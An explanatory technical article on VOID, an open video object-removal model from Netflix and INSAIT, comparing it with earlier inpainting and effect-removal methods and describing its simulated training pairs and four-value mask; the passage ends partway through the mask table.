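# VOID, Netflix's open model for removing objects from video

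## What VOID does and why removing an object can change a whole scene

VOID, short for Video Object and Interaction Deletion, is an AI model for video object removal, which means editing a clip so that a chosen object appears never to have been there. The simplest tools for this fill in only the patch of picture where the object was. If a user removes a person holding a guitar, these tools would leave the guitar hanging in the air. VOID also changes the rest of the scene to fit the object's absence, so the guitar falls.

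Netflix developed VOID with INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University in Bulgaria. The paper, *VOID* (2026), is a preprint dated 3 April 2026, and the model was released the same day, according to AI Beat (2026), a small blog. Of the paper's six authors, William Harvey, Benjamin Klein, Zhuoning Yuan and Ta-Ying Cheng are affiliated with Netflix, Luc Van Gool with INSAIT, and Saman Motamed, the first author, with both. VOID has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and run it. The model page for Netflix's *VOID* lists the licence as Apache 2.0.

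Two months later, Yuan, Cheng, Klein and colleagues returned to VOID in a post on Netflix's technology blog, *Toward More Controllable AI Video Editing* (2026). They say the work was motivated by the need to cut trailers, teasers and short social-media videos from existing Netflix footage, where removing an unwanted object without breaking the scene's physical continuity can take hours of specialised manual work. They present VOID as research, though. TVBEurope's *Netflix tech team publishes two research papers on AI editing* quotes Netflix as saying that the model has several limitations to overcome before it reaches production quality.

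### The domino example

Motamed and Harvey's paper opens with a row of dominoes toppling one after another, and a yellow block near the end of the row falls with them. If you remove the three tiles in the middle, the chain should stop at the gap, and the yellow block should still be standing when the clip ends.

A digital video is a series of still frames, each a grid of pixels. Even a simple removal tool needs a mask, which marks the region each pixel belongs to in every frame. The simplest mask has two values, one for the object and one for everything else. Drawing a mask by hand for every frame would be tedious, so a VOID user clicks on a few points of the object and a separate program, Segment Anything 2, outlines it throughout the clip.

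Inpainting means filling a marked region with plausible content. An inpainting tool that receives the domino clip and a mask of the three middle tiles fills in the surface behind them, and may do it very well. But the later tiles lie outside the mask, so the tool keeps the original footage of them falling. The edited clip therefore shows tiles beyond the gap toppling with nothing touching them. A viewer might notice nothing wrong in any single frame, because the error is in the order of events.

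The domino example is easy in one respect. The camera filmed the yellow block standing before it fell, so an editor could in principle copy that picture from the earlier frames into the later ones. Motamed and colleagues pair it with an example where copying doesn't work. Hands interfere with some spinning tops, and once the hands are removed, the tops should keep spinning. No frame of the original shows that uninterrupted motion, so a person or a model has to invent it.

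### Filling the background, correcting the light, changing the motion

Video object removal covers at least three tasks, and a method can be good at one while failing at the next.

Filling in the background is the easiest part of removing an object. Suppose a passer-by walks in front of a brick wall. The tool only has to change the pixels inside the mask that covers the passer-by. Most of the wall is visible at some point as the passer-by moves, so the tool can copy bricks from those frames. It has to invent any bricks that never come into view, but almost any reasonable ones will do.

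Objects also change the light around them. One of the real clips on which Motamed and colleagues tried VOID shows the tower of Big Ben, and when the tower goes, its bright reflection has to go too. Shadows and reflections are photometric effects, and they fall outside the object's outline, so a tool that works only inside the mask will miss them. Researchers were already at work on this task when VOID appeared. Adobe Research's *Object-WIPER* (2026) describes an experimental system that removes an object together with its shadow and other visual effects, and Ekin, Sanli and colleagues, in *BeyondMasks*, offer a benchmark for the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision that checks whether methods do so. (They speak of "causal and physical aftereffects", but the examples they give are shadows, reflections and light effects. A good score there would not tell anyone whether a method can make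 a guitar fall.)

Correcting the light is harder than filling a background, but the original footage still helps a great deal. Motamed and colleagues point out that a shadowed surface, such as a floor, should keep the same shape and motion in the edited video as in the input. The tool has to find the shadow and correct the brightness and colour, but it can take the rest from the original footage.

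That help mostly disappears with physical interactions, where an object supports, blocks or hits something else. In an example from Yuan and Cheng's blog post, they used Generative Omnimatte, an earlier system that handles shadows and reflections, to remove the object that was moving a pool float. The object vanished, but the float kept moving with nothing left in the scene to move it. To repair that clip, a model would have to infer that the float's motion depended on the missing object, predict what the float would have done without it, and generate that motion.

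The clips that Motamed and colleagues collected show many forms of this dependence. A kettlebell presses a dent into a pillow. Two cars collide, and without one of them there would be no crash. A paint roller leaves paint that stays in view long after the roller has moved on, so removing the roller means removing the paint too. A cat and a human hand push a Jenga tower at the same time, and removing the cat should cancel only the cat's share of the push. Some children switch on a blender, and without them it should stay off. Recognizing this last dependence takes some knowledge of what blenders are for, because the children act on the blender through a switch and a motor.

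Many shots need all of this at once. To remove a guitarist, for example, the model must fill in the wall behind them, erase their shadow from the floor, and show the guitar falling, with its own shadow moving to match.

### The task as a function

Motamed and colleagues define the task as a function. The input video $V$ is a sequence of frames $I_1, \dots, I_T$. The mask $M_o$ is a matching sequence $m_1, \dots, m_T$, one for each frame, that marks the object or objects to remove, $O$. The function $f$ takes both and returns a new video:

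$$\hat{V} = f(V, M_o)$$

The output $\hat{V}$ is a counterfactual video, which shows how the same scene would have unfolded without $O$. To produce it, $f$ must remove the object, regenerate the regions the object affected, and preserve everything else.

These requirements conflict. Returning the clip unchanged would preserve everything but remove nothing, while generating the whole clip afresh would allow any change in motion but might also change an actor's face. That risk is real with current editing models. When Yuan and colleagues asked a model named Ditto to replace a background with a coastal highway in California, it altered the entire scene. So $f$ needs a boundary between what the object affected and what it did not, and much of the physical judgement is in placing that boundary. The yellow block falls for no reason if the boundary is too tight, and the model may redraw things that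 had nothing to do with the dominoes if it is too loose.

VOID aims to show what would happen if an object were missing from the first frame onwards while everything else began as it did in the original. The simulated collisions in its training data follow this rule: Motamed and colleagues delete one object, give all the others the same starting conditions as before, and run the physics again. If the removed object is a guitarist, the guitar starts in mid-air and drops. If it is a person holding a balloon on a string, the balloon rises. Yuan and colleagues describe VOID more broadly, as reconstructing the scene as if the object was never there, and INSAIT likewise speaks of a scene filmed without the person from the start. Taken literally, those descriptions would put the guitar on a stand or in its case, since nobody would have been holding it. VOID's narrower rule suits an editor who wants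 to keep the shot's opening composition, but it does produce some odd sequences of events.

### The two kinds of model inside VOID

The formula leaves open how $f$ finds out what would have happened. VOID splits the work between two kinds of model.

One of the models VOID uses is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Motamed and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro for their main results. Training on very large amounts of text and pictures gives VLMs a good deal of everyday knowledge, including what tends to happen to things that nobody is holding. In VOID, the VLM receives the clip and the object's mask, lists the other objects that the removal would affect, and estimates where they would end up. Its answers go into a more detailed mask, which marks where the next model may make changes.

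That next model, which produces the pixels, is a video diffusion model. To train one, developers add random noise to existing videos and have the model learn to remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove a little at each step until it has produced a new video. (VOID's code takes 50 steps by default.) For editing, the model also receives the original clip and the mask, which steer each step towards that particular scene. VOID builds on CogVideoX, a diffusion model with 5 billion parameters, which Motamed and colleagues call relatively lightweight.

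Anything a diffusion model of this kind has learned about falling or colliding comes from its training videos, because it contains no equations of motion. Motamed and colleagues say that current video generators often produce scenes that are "pixel-perfect yet physically implausible". They are betting that a model like CogVideoX has already learned something about how things move, that training on the right examples can bring this out, and that a VLM can supply the reasoning about causes.

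In the *VOID* code repository, Motamed, Harvey and colleagues also ask users for an input that the formula does not mention, a short sentence describing the scene as it should look after the removal. For a sample clip in which the user removes a glass, the sentence is "A lime falls on the table." For one in which a rubber duck blocks a ball, it is "A ball rolls off the table." Both sentences describe the outcome. The sentence for the kettlebell clip, "Two pillows are on the table," reveals much less, since it leaves out whether the pillow has a dent. These descriptions complicate any claim about what VOID infers by itself. When the lime falls, the diffusion model, the VLM and the user's description may each be partly responsible.

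### Why real footage has no correct answer

Motamed and colleagues acknowledge that real footage has no true counterfactual video to compare with VOID's output. The camera recorded only what happened with the object present.

When nothing in a scene moves, a film crew can record almost exactly what the scene should look like after an object is removed. They lock the camera in place, film a room with a chair in it, then carry the chair out and film again. In the second take, both the chair and its shadow are gone. This kind of comparison works for photometric effects such as shadows, and Ekin and Sanli's benchmark includes reference videos without the object.

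When objects collide and fall, their motion changes from one take to the next. A hand will not push a row of dominoes the same way twice, and a cat is unlikely to repeat its approach to a Jenga tower. Filming the guitar's fall without the guitarist would be even harder, because the crew would need a rig to hold the guitar exactly where the guitarist had held it and release it on the first frame, and the rig would be visible in the shot.

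The original video also does not always determine what should happen once an object is removed. It does not show how the guitar's weight is distributed or how slippery the floor is, and small differences in either could decide whether the guitar lands on its back or topples onto its side. Several outcomes could be acceptable, so requiring a result to match even a perfect recording of one of them would be too strict.

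This makes both training and testing difficult. To learn $f$, a model needs paired examples of the input and the correct output, and INSAIT describes real training data of this kind as scarce. The two teams therefore used computer simulation, where it is easy to delete an object and rerun the scene from an identical start. Real test clips also had no correct output to compare against, so the researchers could only assess whether a result looked right. They had 25 people choose among the outputs of seven models and had VLMs give scores. These judgements measure plausibility, so a guitar that falls somewhat too slowly could still do well if it looks natural.

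## Removal methods before VOID, 2021 to early 2026

Earlier removal methods faced the same shortage of paired examples, and each used a different workaround. Their training data explains much of what they can remove and what they leave behind.

### Omnimatte: layers that include the shadow

*Omnimatte* (Lu, Cole and colleagues, 2021) needed no training examples beyond the clip itself. It splits a video into a background picture and one semi-transparent layer for each moving object. Each layer holds the object along with its shadow, reflection, dust or ripples, so an editor can remove them all by leaving out that layer.

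The user supplies rough masks that do not cover the shadows. A neural network receives the masks one at a time and must produce layers that, when stacked, reproduce every frame of the clip. A walking person's mask has roughly the same shape and motion as the person's shadow, so the network can predict the shadow more easily from that mask than from a nearby dog's, and the shadow tends to end up in the person's layer. A penalty on opaque pixels keeps one layer from filling the whole frame.

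All this works by correlation, without modeling cause. In a tennis clip, the player's layer included the racket, although the mask had left it out. In a clip of a bus station, two people were walking at the same speed, and one person's reflection in a window appeared in the other's layer. Similarly, if a guitar moves with its player, removing the player would probably remove the guitar too, whereas VOID should make it fall.

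Omnimatte also assumes a still background, and it was slow. *OmnimatteZero* (2025) puts the first methods of this kind at 3 to 8.5 hours per video. (OmnimatteZero itself uses a ready-made video diffusion model without further training, and takes 0.04 seconds per frame.)

### ProPainter: copying pixels along estimated motion

ProPainter (Shangchen Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is an inpainting method that relies on optical flow, an estimate of where each pixel moves from one frame to the next. According to *DiffuEraser* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025), ProPainter first estimates the motion inside the hole that the object leaves, then copies background pixels along that motion from frames where they are visible. For anything that no frame shows, it uses a transformer, a type of neural network that relates distant parts of its input to one another.

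ProPainter's copying works well because the copied pixels come from the footage itself. Its transformer is the weak part, and Li and colleagues report blurring and mosaic-like artefacts when the mask is large. Like other inpainting tools, ProPainter leaves everything outside the masked area unchanged.

### Generative Omnimatte and its trimask

In *Generative Omnimatte*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2024) kept the idea of layers but used a video diffusion model, Lumiere, to generate whatever the object had hidden. VOID starts from the weights they released, so their choices matter more here than any other team's.

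Lee and colleagues first checked whether Lumiere already connected objects with their shadows. Models like Lumiere use attention, a set of weights that determine how much each part of the picture draws on every other part. They added noise to a real clip, had Lumiere remove it, and found that the shadowed areas drew on the object that cast the shadow. They reasoned that, given this link, a small set of examples would be enough to teach Lumiere to remove an object together with its shadow. They called the resulting model Casper, after the cartoon ghost.

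An ordinary mask would mark the shadow as something to keep, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a trimask, which has three values:

- 0 for objects to remove
- 1 for objects to keep
- 0.5 for the background, which may contain effects to erase

Suppose a clip shows a person and a dog. If both are set to 0, Casper should produce the empty background. If the person is set to 0 and the dog to 1, it should produce a video of the dog alone with its shadow. A further step compares the two outputs to extract the dog's layer.

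Casper also receives the original pixels of the object it has to remove. Inpainting models usually blank these out, so they have to recognise a reflection without the reflected object in their input.

The measurements do not strongly support the trimask. Lee and colleagues measured PSNR, which expresses in decibels how closely a video's pixels match a reference (higher is better), on ten synthetic scenes. The trimask version scored 38.38, compared with 38.24 for an ordinary mask with the object's pixels left in and 38.58 with them blanked out. Lee and colleagues say these scenes may not show the full effect and point to real clips, including one in which a model trained on ordinary masks removed an umbrella that was supposed to stay. Motamed and colleagues later objected that the trimask's middle value covers almost the whole frame, and they changed the mask for VOID.

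#### What Casper learned from

Casper's training set had only about 1,640 examples, from four sources. Lee and colleagues took 31 scenes with real shadows and reflections on which earlier omnimatte methods had worked well. Another 15 examples, which added splashes and ripples, came from fixed-camera web videos in which an object enters or leaves the frame, so the same view exists with and without it. For 1,024 more, they cut an object out of one video and pasted it onto another, using the untouched second video as the correct answer. Pasted objects cast no shadows, and too many of these clips could make Casper worse at removing effects, so they were sampled only about 2% of the time during training.

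The remaining 569 came from Kubric, a program that generates simulated scenes, and made up about 48% of the training mix. Lee and colleagues produced the version without an object by making the object transparent, which they say preserves "the physical interactions and motion of the remaining scene elements". If one ball hits another and the first is made transparent, the second still shoots off sideways with nothing touching it, and the model is trained on this as the correct result.

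That is reasonable for erasing shadows and reflections while leaving the rest alone, but it is the wrong thing for a model to learn for VOID's purposes. Casper's failures fit this account, since it leaves poles bent and trampolines pressed down after removing whatever bent or pressed them. Lee and colleagues attributed this to the lack of deformations in the training data and thought that adding some might fix it.

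They also used the same data to train a second Casper on CogVideoX, the model underneath VOID. It was much faster, taking 66 seconds for an 85-frame video at 384 × 672 pixels, while the Lumiere version took about 12 minutes for 80 frames at 224 × 128, before enlarging them. The hardware differed, so the comparison is rough. VOID therefore began with a model that was good at shadows but had learned to keep every other object moving as before. Motamed and colleagues write that their own training "re-enables" CogVideoX's capacity for plausible motion, which suggests they saw the problem in much the same way.

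### DiffuEraser and MiniMax-Remover: better filling

Two methods from 2025 focused on filling the hole left by the removed object. DiffuEraser, from Alibaba, addresses ProPainter's weakness with large holes by adding a diffusion model. It runs ProPainter first, converts the result back into noise, and mixes that into the diffusion model's starting noise. This gives the model a rough fill to refine, which makes it less likely to produce meaningless texture or an unwanted object.

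DiffuEraser can process only 22 frames at once, so the background it invents might change from one stretch of video to the next. To reduce this, it first processes frames sampled from the whole video, then uses those results to guide the rest. Li and colleagues trained it on about 3.2 million ordinary clips with randomly shaped, moving masks. This training needs no special filming, because the original clips show what belongs in the masked areas.

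In *MiniMax-Remover*, Zi, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to make removal faster and more reliable. They dropped the text input, which they considered unnecessary or ambiguous for removal, and cut the number of noise-removal steps to as few as six. They also trained the model with masks taken from unrelated videos. If a dog-shaped mask covers a patch of empty lawn, the correct filling is more lawn, so the model learns not to draw a dog just because the hole is shaped like one.

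Even so, it sometimes redrew the object it was supposed to erase, and Zi and colleagues traced these failures to particular patterns in the starting noise. They had people pick 10,000 of the model's own good results. They calculated which changes to the noise would push the model towards redrawing the original object, then trained the model to reach the good result from that "bad noise" anyway. On 90 clips from DAVIS, a standard video collection, this raised the success rate at 50 steps from 72% to 91%, as judged by OpenAI's o3 model. With six steps, the rate was 82%.

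But the judge was asked whether the target object was gone, so a clip could count as a success even if the object's shadow remained. Neither method had training pairs made to show an object's effects disappearing along with it.

### ROSE and EffectErase: large sets of pairs

In *ROSE*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a set of 16,678 pairs of six-second videos. They rendered each pair in Unreal Engine, a game engine, with an object visible in one version and hidden in the other. The engine recalculates the light, so hiding the object also removes its shadow. The pairs cover shadows, reflections, mirrors, light sources and translucent objects, along with scenes where the object has little effect on its surroundings.

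The pairs also show exactly where an object's effects are. Miao and colleagues subtract one version from the other and mark every pixel that differs by more than a small threshold. If $x$ is the pixel in the original and $\tilde{x}$ the same pixel without the object, the map $d$ is

$$d = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert_2 > 0.09 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

During training, ROSE has to predict this map as well as produce the video, which pushes it to locate the effects.

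Like Casper, ROSE receives the whole original video, including the object. Miao and colleagues tested this choice separately and found that, compared with blanking out the object, it raised the average PSNR on their synthetic test from 27.3 to 30.8. For mirrors, it rose from 22.6 to 28.5.

In March 2026, a month before VOID, *EffectErase* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) went further with 60,000 pairs, some rendered and some filmed. For the filmed pairs, the researchers put cameras on tripods in 293 places and recorded each scene with and without the object. They wrote an app to lock the exposure and focus between takes, and triggered it over Bluetooth to avoid touching the device.

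Rendered scenes yield many pairs cheaply. Each object in a scene can be absent from both versions, present in both, or present only in the first, which makes it an object to remove. With $n$ objects there are $3^n$ combinations, of which $2^n$ remove nothing. With $m$ camera set-ups, that leaves

$$(3^n - 2^n) \times m$$

pairs, or 19 per camera for a scene with three objects.

EffectErase learns to insert objects as well as remove them. The two tasks change the same parts of the picture, because a person's shadow has to be added or erased along with the person. Fu and colleagues therefore train the model to focus on the same regions for both tasks.

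Fu and colleagues' pairs also include some physical contact. One of their five types of effect is deformation, where an object pushes a curtain, grass or a net out of shape and the model has to restore it. This is closer to VOID's task than anything in ROSE. But they set the motions in their rendered scenes by hand, and they describe no step that recalculates how the other objects would move after one is removed.

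### Editors that take an instruction

Some editors need no mask. Runway's Aleph, a commercial system, takes a written instruction such as "remove the person". When Motamed and colleagues compared Aleph with VOID, their instructions named the object to remove and also described what should happen next, for example that a held object should fall naturally. Aleph therefore had to render the consequences of the removal but not work them out.

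Without that help, an editor has to depend on what its model has learned about the physical world. Motamed and colleagues say video generators are often weak in this area, and Ekin and colleagues cite two earlier benchmarks, VideoPhy and VideoPhy-2, that suggest the same. Motamed and colleagues also note that a text prompt often cannot specify every effect precisely.

*DualEraser* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a month after VOID, uses both text and a mask. The prompt names the object, lists its effects, such as smoke or ripples, and describes the scene that should remain. The mask gives the object's exact location, which matters when a crowd contains several similar people.

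Chen and colleagues also found that, as training went on, one such model got better at copying backgrounds but worse at erasing things. Its PSNR on ROSE's test rose from 30.4 to 32.9, while its removal score on varied clips from the internet fell from 0.499 to 0.435. DualEraser therefore uses one model to remove the object and its effects in the early, noisy steps, and another to preserve the background in the later steps.

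### How the methods compare on BeyondMasks

In August 2026, Ekin and colleagues published BeyondMasks, the best common benchmark for these methods, although they did not test VOID on it. It has 180 pairs of clips. Half are real, filmed from a tripod with the object and then without it. For the other half, the researchers used Google's Veo 3 to generate an empty scene and then add the object.

The CORE scoring system uses Gemini 3.1, a vision-language model, as a judge. The model receives the original clip, the clean reference and the edited result, then gives one score from 1 to 5 for removing the object and another for removing its after-effects.

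| Method | PSNR (dB) | Object score | After-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffectErase | 24.12 | 4.015 | 3.162 |
| Generative Omnimatte | 23.81 | 3.771 | 3.021 |
| ROSE | 23.81 | 3.784 | 2.920 |
| DiffuEraser | 25.19 | 3.494 | 2.625 |
| MiniMax-Remover | 23.20 | 3.631 | 2.553 |
| OmnimatteZero | 22.93 | 3.190 | 2.499 |
| ProPainter | 23.60 | 3.063 | 2.368 |
| Lucy Edit (text only) | 18.59 | 1.443 | 1.551 |

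EffectErase led on both scores. DiffuEraser came first on PSNR and the three other conventional measures of video quality, but scored only 2.625 on after-effects. A shadow may cover a small part of the frame, so a method can leave it in place and still match most of the reference.

Even the best after-effect scores are low. Under CORE's rules, a 3 means that the area where the effect was looks noticeably blurred, smudged or badly lit. The three leading methods all trained on pairs that show effects disappearing, which suggests that such pairs matter more than skill at filling holes. Generative Omnimatte came second on after-effects despite having so few training examples, so VOID's starting point was a good one, at least for this kind of work.

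One AI model's score for another's output may be unreliable, so Ekin and colleagues had eight people rate a sample of the results. On after-effects, CORE's correlation with the average human rating was 0.73, close to the 0.79 between the human raters themselves. PSNR's correlation was only 0.28.

Besides lighting effects, the benchmark includes 37 clips in which the object has what Ekin and colleagues call causal physical effects, such as ripples, dust trails, footprints and displaced objects. The six best methods averaged 2.14 on after-effects in this category, against 2.52 for shadows. Only steam had a lower average, at 2.03. Ekin and colleagues do not give a separate figure for displaced objects, the effect most relevant to VOID.

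### The missing pairs

Motamed and colleagues blame the training data for this weakness. They say earlier sets of pairs dealt mostly with photometric effects and gave no guidance on removing an object that physically affects others. That fits how these teams built their pairs. Making an object transparent in Kubric or invisible in Unreal Engine changes the scene's lighting but leaves the other objects on their original paths.

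EffectErase's curtains, grass and nets are a partial exception. But once the object is removed, a curtain only has to hang normally, which a second take can record. If a guitarist or one of two colliding balls is removed, the guitar or the remaining ball must follow a new path from frame to frame. None of these teams describes training pairs that show such a path.

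## Simulated pairs of scenes with and without the object

To make pairs that show a new path, Motamed and Harvey's team had to run the same events with and without the object. They used a simulator because it can repeat a collision exactly, which isn't possible when filming real objects.

A formula from Ekin and colleagues helps to show what has to change. They write a frame without the object as

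$$V_t^{bg} = R(S_t, \emptyset)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the scene at time $t$, $R$ is the rendering step that turns the state into a picture, and $\emptyset$ means no object. The state is the same as in the original video, so only the picture changes. This works for a shadow on a wall, since the wall would have been there without the object.

In a collision, the object also affects the state of everything else. Let $F$ be the physics that takes the scene from one moment to the next. With the object $O$ present, $S_{t+1} = F(S_t, O)$. Without it, the scene has the same start but follows

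$$\hat{S}_0 = S_0, \qquad \hat{S}_{t+1} = F(\hat{S}_t, \emptyset)$$

and the renderer draws $R(\hat{S}_t, \emptyset)$. Teams that made an object transparent or invisible took it out of $R$ but left it in $F$. Motamed and colleagues took it out of both. They made about 6,400 pairs, roughly 1,900 of them with Kubric and 4,500 from recordings of a person handling household objects.

### Running a Kubric scene twice

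Kubric joins two existing programs: PyBullet, which calculates how objects move and collide, and Blender, which draws the result. Greff, Belletti and colleagues (2022), in *Kubric*, describe how a short script can build a random scene, simulate it and render it, then repeat this with new random numbers for as many scenes as a researcher wants. Motamed and colleagues add a second run to each scene:

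1. The script picks several objects from Google Scanned Objects, a collection of about 1,000 3D scans of household items.
2. It gives them random starting positions and velocities.
3. PyBullet calculates how they move, fall and hit one another.
4. Blender renders the result as the input video, $V$.
5. The script deletes one or more objects, puts all the others back exactly as they started, and has PyBullet calculate the motion again.
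6. Blender renders this new motion as the correct output, $\hat{V}$.

In the code that Motamed and colleagues released, the deleted objects are ones that the script launches at a target, so the target takes a different path without them.

The two runs must not differ by chance, or the model would learn to make changes unrelated to the object's removal. Greff and colleagues designed Kubric to give the same results even on different machines, which helps prevent chance differences.

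### A collision with numbers

Suppose two balls of equal mass, each with a radius of 0.1 metres, slide along a line without friction. Ball A starts at 0 metres and moves right at 3 metres per second. Ball B starts at 2.2 metres and moves left at 1 metre per second. Their surfaces are 2 metres apart and the gap closes at 4 metres per second, so they collide after half a second.

Suppose also that the balls separate at half the speed at which they met. Momentum stays the same through the collision, so their new velocities $v_A$ and $v_B$ satisfy

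$$v_A + v_B = 3 - 1 = 2, \qquad v_B - v_A = 0.5 \times 4 = 2$$

This gives $v_A = 0$ and $v_B = 2$. Ball A stops dead and ball B bounces back to the right. If the script now deletes A and runs the scene again, B meets nothing and keeps moving left. The positions, in metres, are:

| Time (s) | A in the input | B in the input | B in the correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
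| 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

B moves identically in both videos for the first half-second, so the model should leave it unchanged. After that, the two versions of B move apart at 3 metres per second.

In the correct output, B also passes through the 1.5-metre mark at 0.7 seconds, when A is sitting there in the input. The model therefore can't fill A's place with only background, because B has to appear there.

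### HUMOTO: taking away the person

Scenes of household objects colliding differ greatly from most film shots, in which people pick things up and use them. To cover such interactions, Motamed and colleagues used *HUMOTO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the University of Texas at Austin and Adobe Research. (This is a different Lu from the one who led Omnimatte.) *HUMOTO* contains 736 sequences with 63 objects, a little over two hours in all. One performer wore a suit and gloves with motion sensors while two depth cameras tracked the objects. The performer followed scripts written with a language model, such as preparing a simple meal or taking something out of a drawer.

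Artists built the 3D objects and cleaned up the recorded motion. Hands in such recordings often sink into the things they hold or hover beside them. In HUMOTO, objects sink into the body by an average of 0.0068 centimetres, compared with averages of 0.06 to 0.22 centimetres in the four other datasets that Lu and colleagues measured.

The released code turns a sequence into a pair by first transferring the performer's movements to one of two ready-made characters, Remy or Sophie. Blender then renders the scene with the character, and again without it. The documentation's example command produces five-second videos, each with 60 frames at 12 frames per second.

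In a Kubric scene, PyBullet calculates every object's path, but a mug in a HUMOTO scene follows a recorded path. If only the person were deleted, the mug would still rise to where their mouth had been. The version without the person therefore needs a physics simulation to take over from the recording, so that the mug drops.

Someone also has to decide which objects the simulation may move, such as a mug that was in the person's hand, and which should stay where they are, such as a table. Motamed and colleagues set this by hand for each sequence, in a file that lists objects as static or dynamic. So the "correct" outputs depend partly on human judgement. If someone wrongly marked a shelf as static, for example, the model would learn that the shelf stays up without the person holding it.

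A mug dropped from one metre reaches the floor in about 0.45 seconds. A video at 12 frames per second shows it falling in only five frames, after it has dropped about 3, 14, 31, 55 and 85 centimetres. The growing gaps between those positions are the clip's only direct evidence of how gravity accelerates objects. In most of the remaining frames, the mug is probably lying on the floor.

Lu and colleagues had suggested rendering their scenes with objects added or removed to capture differences in shadows and reflections. VOID's pairs also capture the physical consequences of removing an object.

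### Changing the camera and the surfaces

There are 736 sequences and about 4,500 pairs, so each sequence must appear about six times on average, or more if the team left some out. Motamed and colleagues change the textures of the objects, the wall and the person between repeats. Otherwise the model might associate a mug's fall with one particular texture.

For both sources, they also randomise the camera's path and zoom. When a camera pans to the left, everything in the picture slides to the right, including things that the removed object never touched. A model trained only with fixed cameras could mistake this for the movement of objects. With varied cameras, it has to tell the motion caused by the object from the motion caused by the camera, and change only the motion caused by the object.

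### What one training example contains

Each finished example is a folder with four files: the video with the object, the video without it, a mask video and a small metadata file. The model learns to produce the second video from the first video and the mask.

The mask marks the removed object and the regions that its removal affects. The rendering software can supply those regions exactly. Kubric can export a map of which pixels belong to which object in each picture, along with the objects' paths and a list of collisions. In the two-ball scene, the affected region would have to cover B's positions in both the input and the correct output, which are metres apart a second or more later.

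Motamed and colleagues then coarsen these exact regions into blocks on a grid. The vision-language model can only estimate the regions roughly on real clips, so a video model trained on exact outlines would get less precise input there than it had in training.

### What the pairs leave out

Kubric treats objects as rigid bodies, which keep their shape whatever hits them. Greff and colleagues write that Kubric did not yet support fog, fire, cloth, soft bodies, motion blur or the blurred backgrounds that a camera lens produces. A rigid-body simulation also can't make water splash. HUMOTO adds hands and moving joints, but its objects are ordinary household items. Motamed and colleagues confirm that the training data has no floating objects and no electrical devices.

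No person remains in any of the correct outputs, because the person is always removed in the HUMOTO pairs and the Kubric scenes contain only objects. VOID therefore can't learn from these pairs how to remove one actor while leaving another untouched, and has to rely on its earlier training for that.

The pairs also include no real camera footage. Earlier work gave some reason to expect rendered clips to help anyway. Greff and colleagues trained a program to estimate optical flow and tested it on KITTI, a set of real driving scenes. Its average error was 4.82 pixels after training on Kubric scenes and 7.63 after training on an older synthetic set in which flat pictures of chairs slide around. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis*, used rendered clips to make a video generator more consistent, for instance when a camera circles a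 scene. Still, Motamed and colleagues report that VOID has trouble when the camera is at an unusual angle or too close to the object, and they suggest looking beyond rendering engines for better training data.

### The balloon and the blender

Motamed and colleagues contrast these gaps with examples of VOID handling effects that its pairs never showed. In one clip, a bear holds a balloon. (The paper's introduction calls the holder a person.) When VOID removes the bear, the balloon floats up. In another clip, children switch on a kitchen blender. When VOID removes the children, the food inside stays still.

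The balloon is better evidence that VOID draws on more than the HUMOTO pairs. In those pairs, objects fall when the person holding them disappears, so a model that had learned only this would have made the balloon fall. CogVideoX's original training could explain why it rose, since the training data probably included many balloons, nearly all of them rising when let go. The vision-language model may also have marked the space above the balloon as where it would go, or the user's text prompt may have mentioned a floating balloon. Running the clip again with a neutral prompt and a mask that leaves equal room above and below could help separate these explanations.

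The video model could have produced the correct blender result without any understanding of switches or electricity. The vision-language model probably connected the children with the motor. Once the mask marks the blender as affected, the video model only has to keep the food still. It may have learned to do that from HUMOTO, where some scenes show the performer stirring food in a bowl. In the versions without the performer, nothing stirs the food.

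Motamed and colleagues present five more clips as showing effects unseen in training, but some of these effects are fairly close to the training data. A stick falls when the dog chewing it disappears, much as a mug falls in a HUMOTO pair. A ball rolls on when a rubber duck no longer blocks it, which is similar to a Kubric collision. VOID could have inherited from Casper the ability to remove Big Ben's reflection.

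All seven clips come from a set of 75 real videos. The paper says that VOID is "frequently able to extrapolate" to new kinds of interaction, but doesn't say how many of the 75 involved a new kind or how often VOID got those right. The successful examples show that such results are possible, but not how often a user should expect them or whether VOID would do as well with a balloon full of ordinary air, which should sink.

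Motamed had already worked on this problem as first author of *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). He and his co-authors asked whether video models learn laws of physics or merely predict pixels well enough to look real, and built a benchmark, Physics-IQ, to test this quantitatively. A comparable test for the balloon and the blender would need many clips of each new effect, chosen before anyone had seen VOID's results on them.

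## Marking what will change: the four-value mask

The simulated pairs came with exact maps of what each removal had changed. A real clip has no such map, so a person or a program has to predict one before VOID can run. Motamed and colleagues decided what the map should record and built a program that draws it from a few clicks.

### Two ambiguities in the trimask

Motamed and colleagues began with the trimask from Generative Omnimatte, whose three values mean "remove", "keep" and "may change". They found it ambiguous in two ways.

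One problem with the trimask is that its "may change" value covers almost the whole frame, since Lee and colleagues marked only a few chosen objects to keep. Suppose a person's shadow fills a twentieth of the picture. The trimask gives the shadow the same value as the untouched wall and floor around it. A model trained on such masks learns to leave most of the changeable area as it is, and it has to work out which parts should change. That can work for a shadow, which is visible in the input, but it is harder for a falling guitar, because the spot where it will land looks like the rest of the floor.

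The other ambiguity concerns pixels that belong to both the removed object and an affected area. In Motamed and colleagues' example, a child catches a ball. Without the child, the ball should keep going and fall to the ground, crossing the place where the child's upper body was. No trimask value suits those pixels, because "remove" doesn't indicate that a ball will pass through, and "may change" doesn't indicate that the child's body has to go.

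### The four values

The quadmask adds a fourth value for the overlap. It is a greyscale video of the same length as the clip, in which every pixel has one of these values:

| Value | Shade | Meaning | In the child's clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | Removed object only | The child's head and feet |
| 63 | Dark grey | Removed object and affected area | The part of the child's body that the ball will cross |
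| 127 | Light grey | Affected area only | The ball in the child's hands, and its new path beyond the child |
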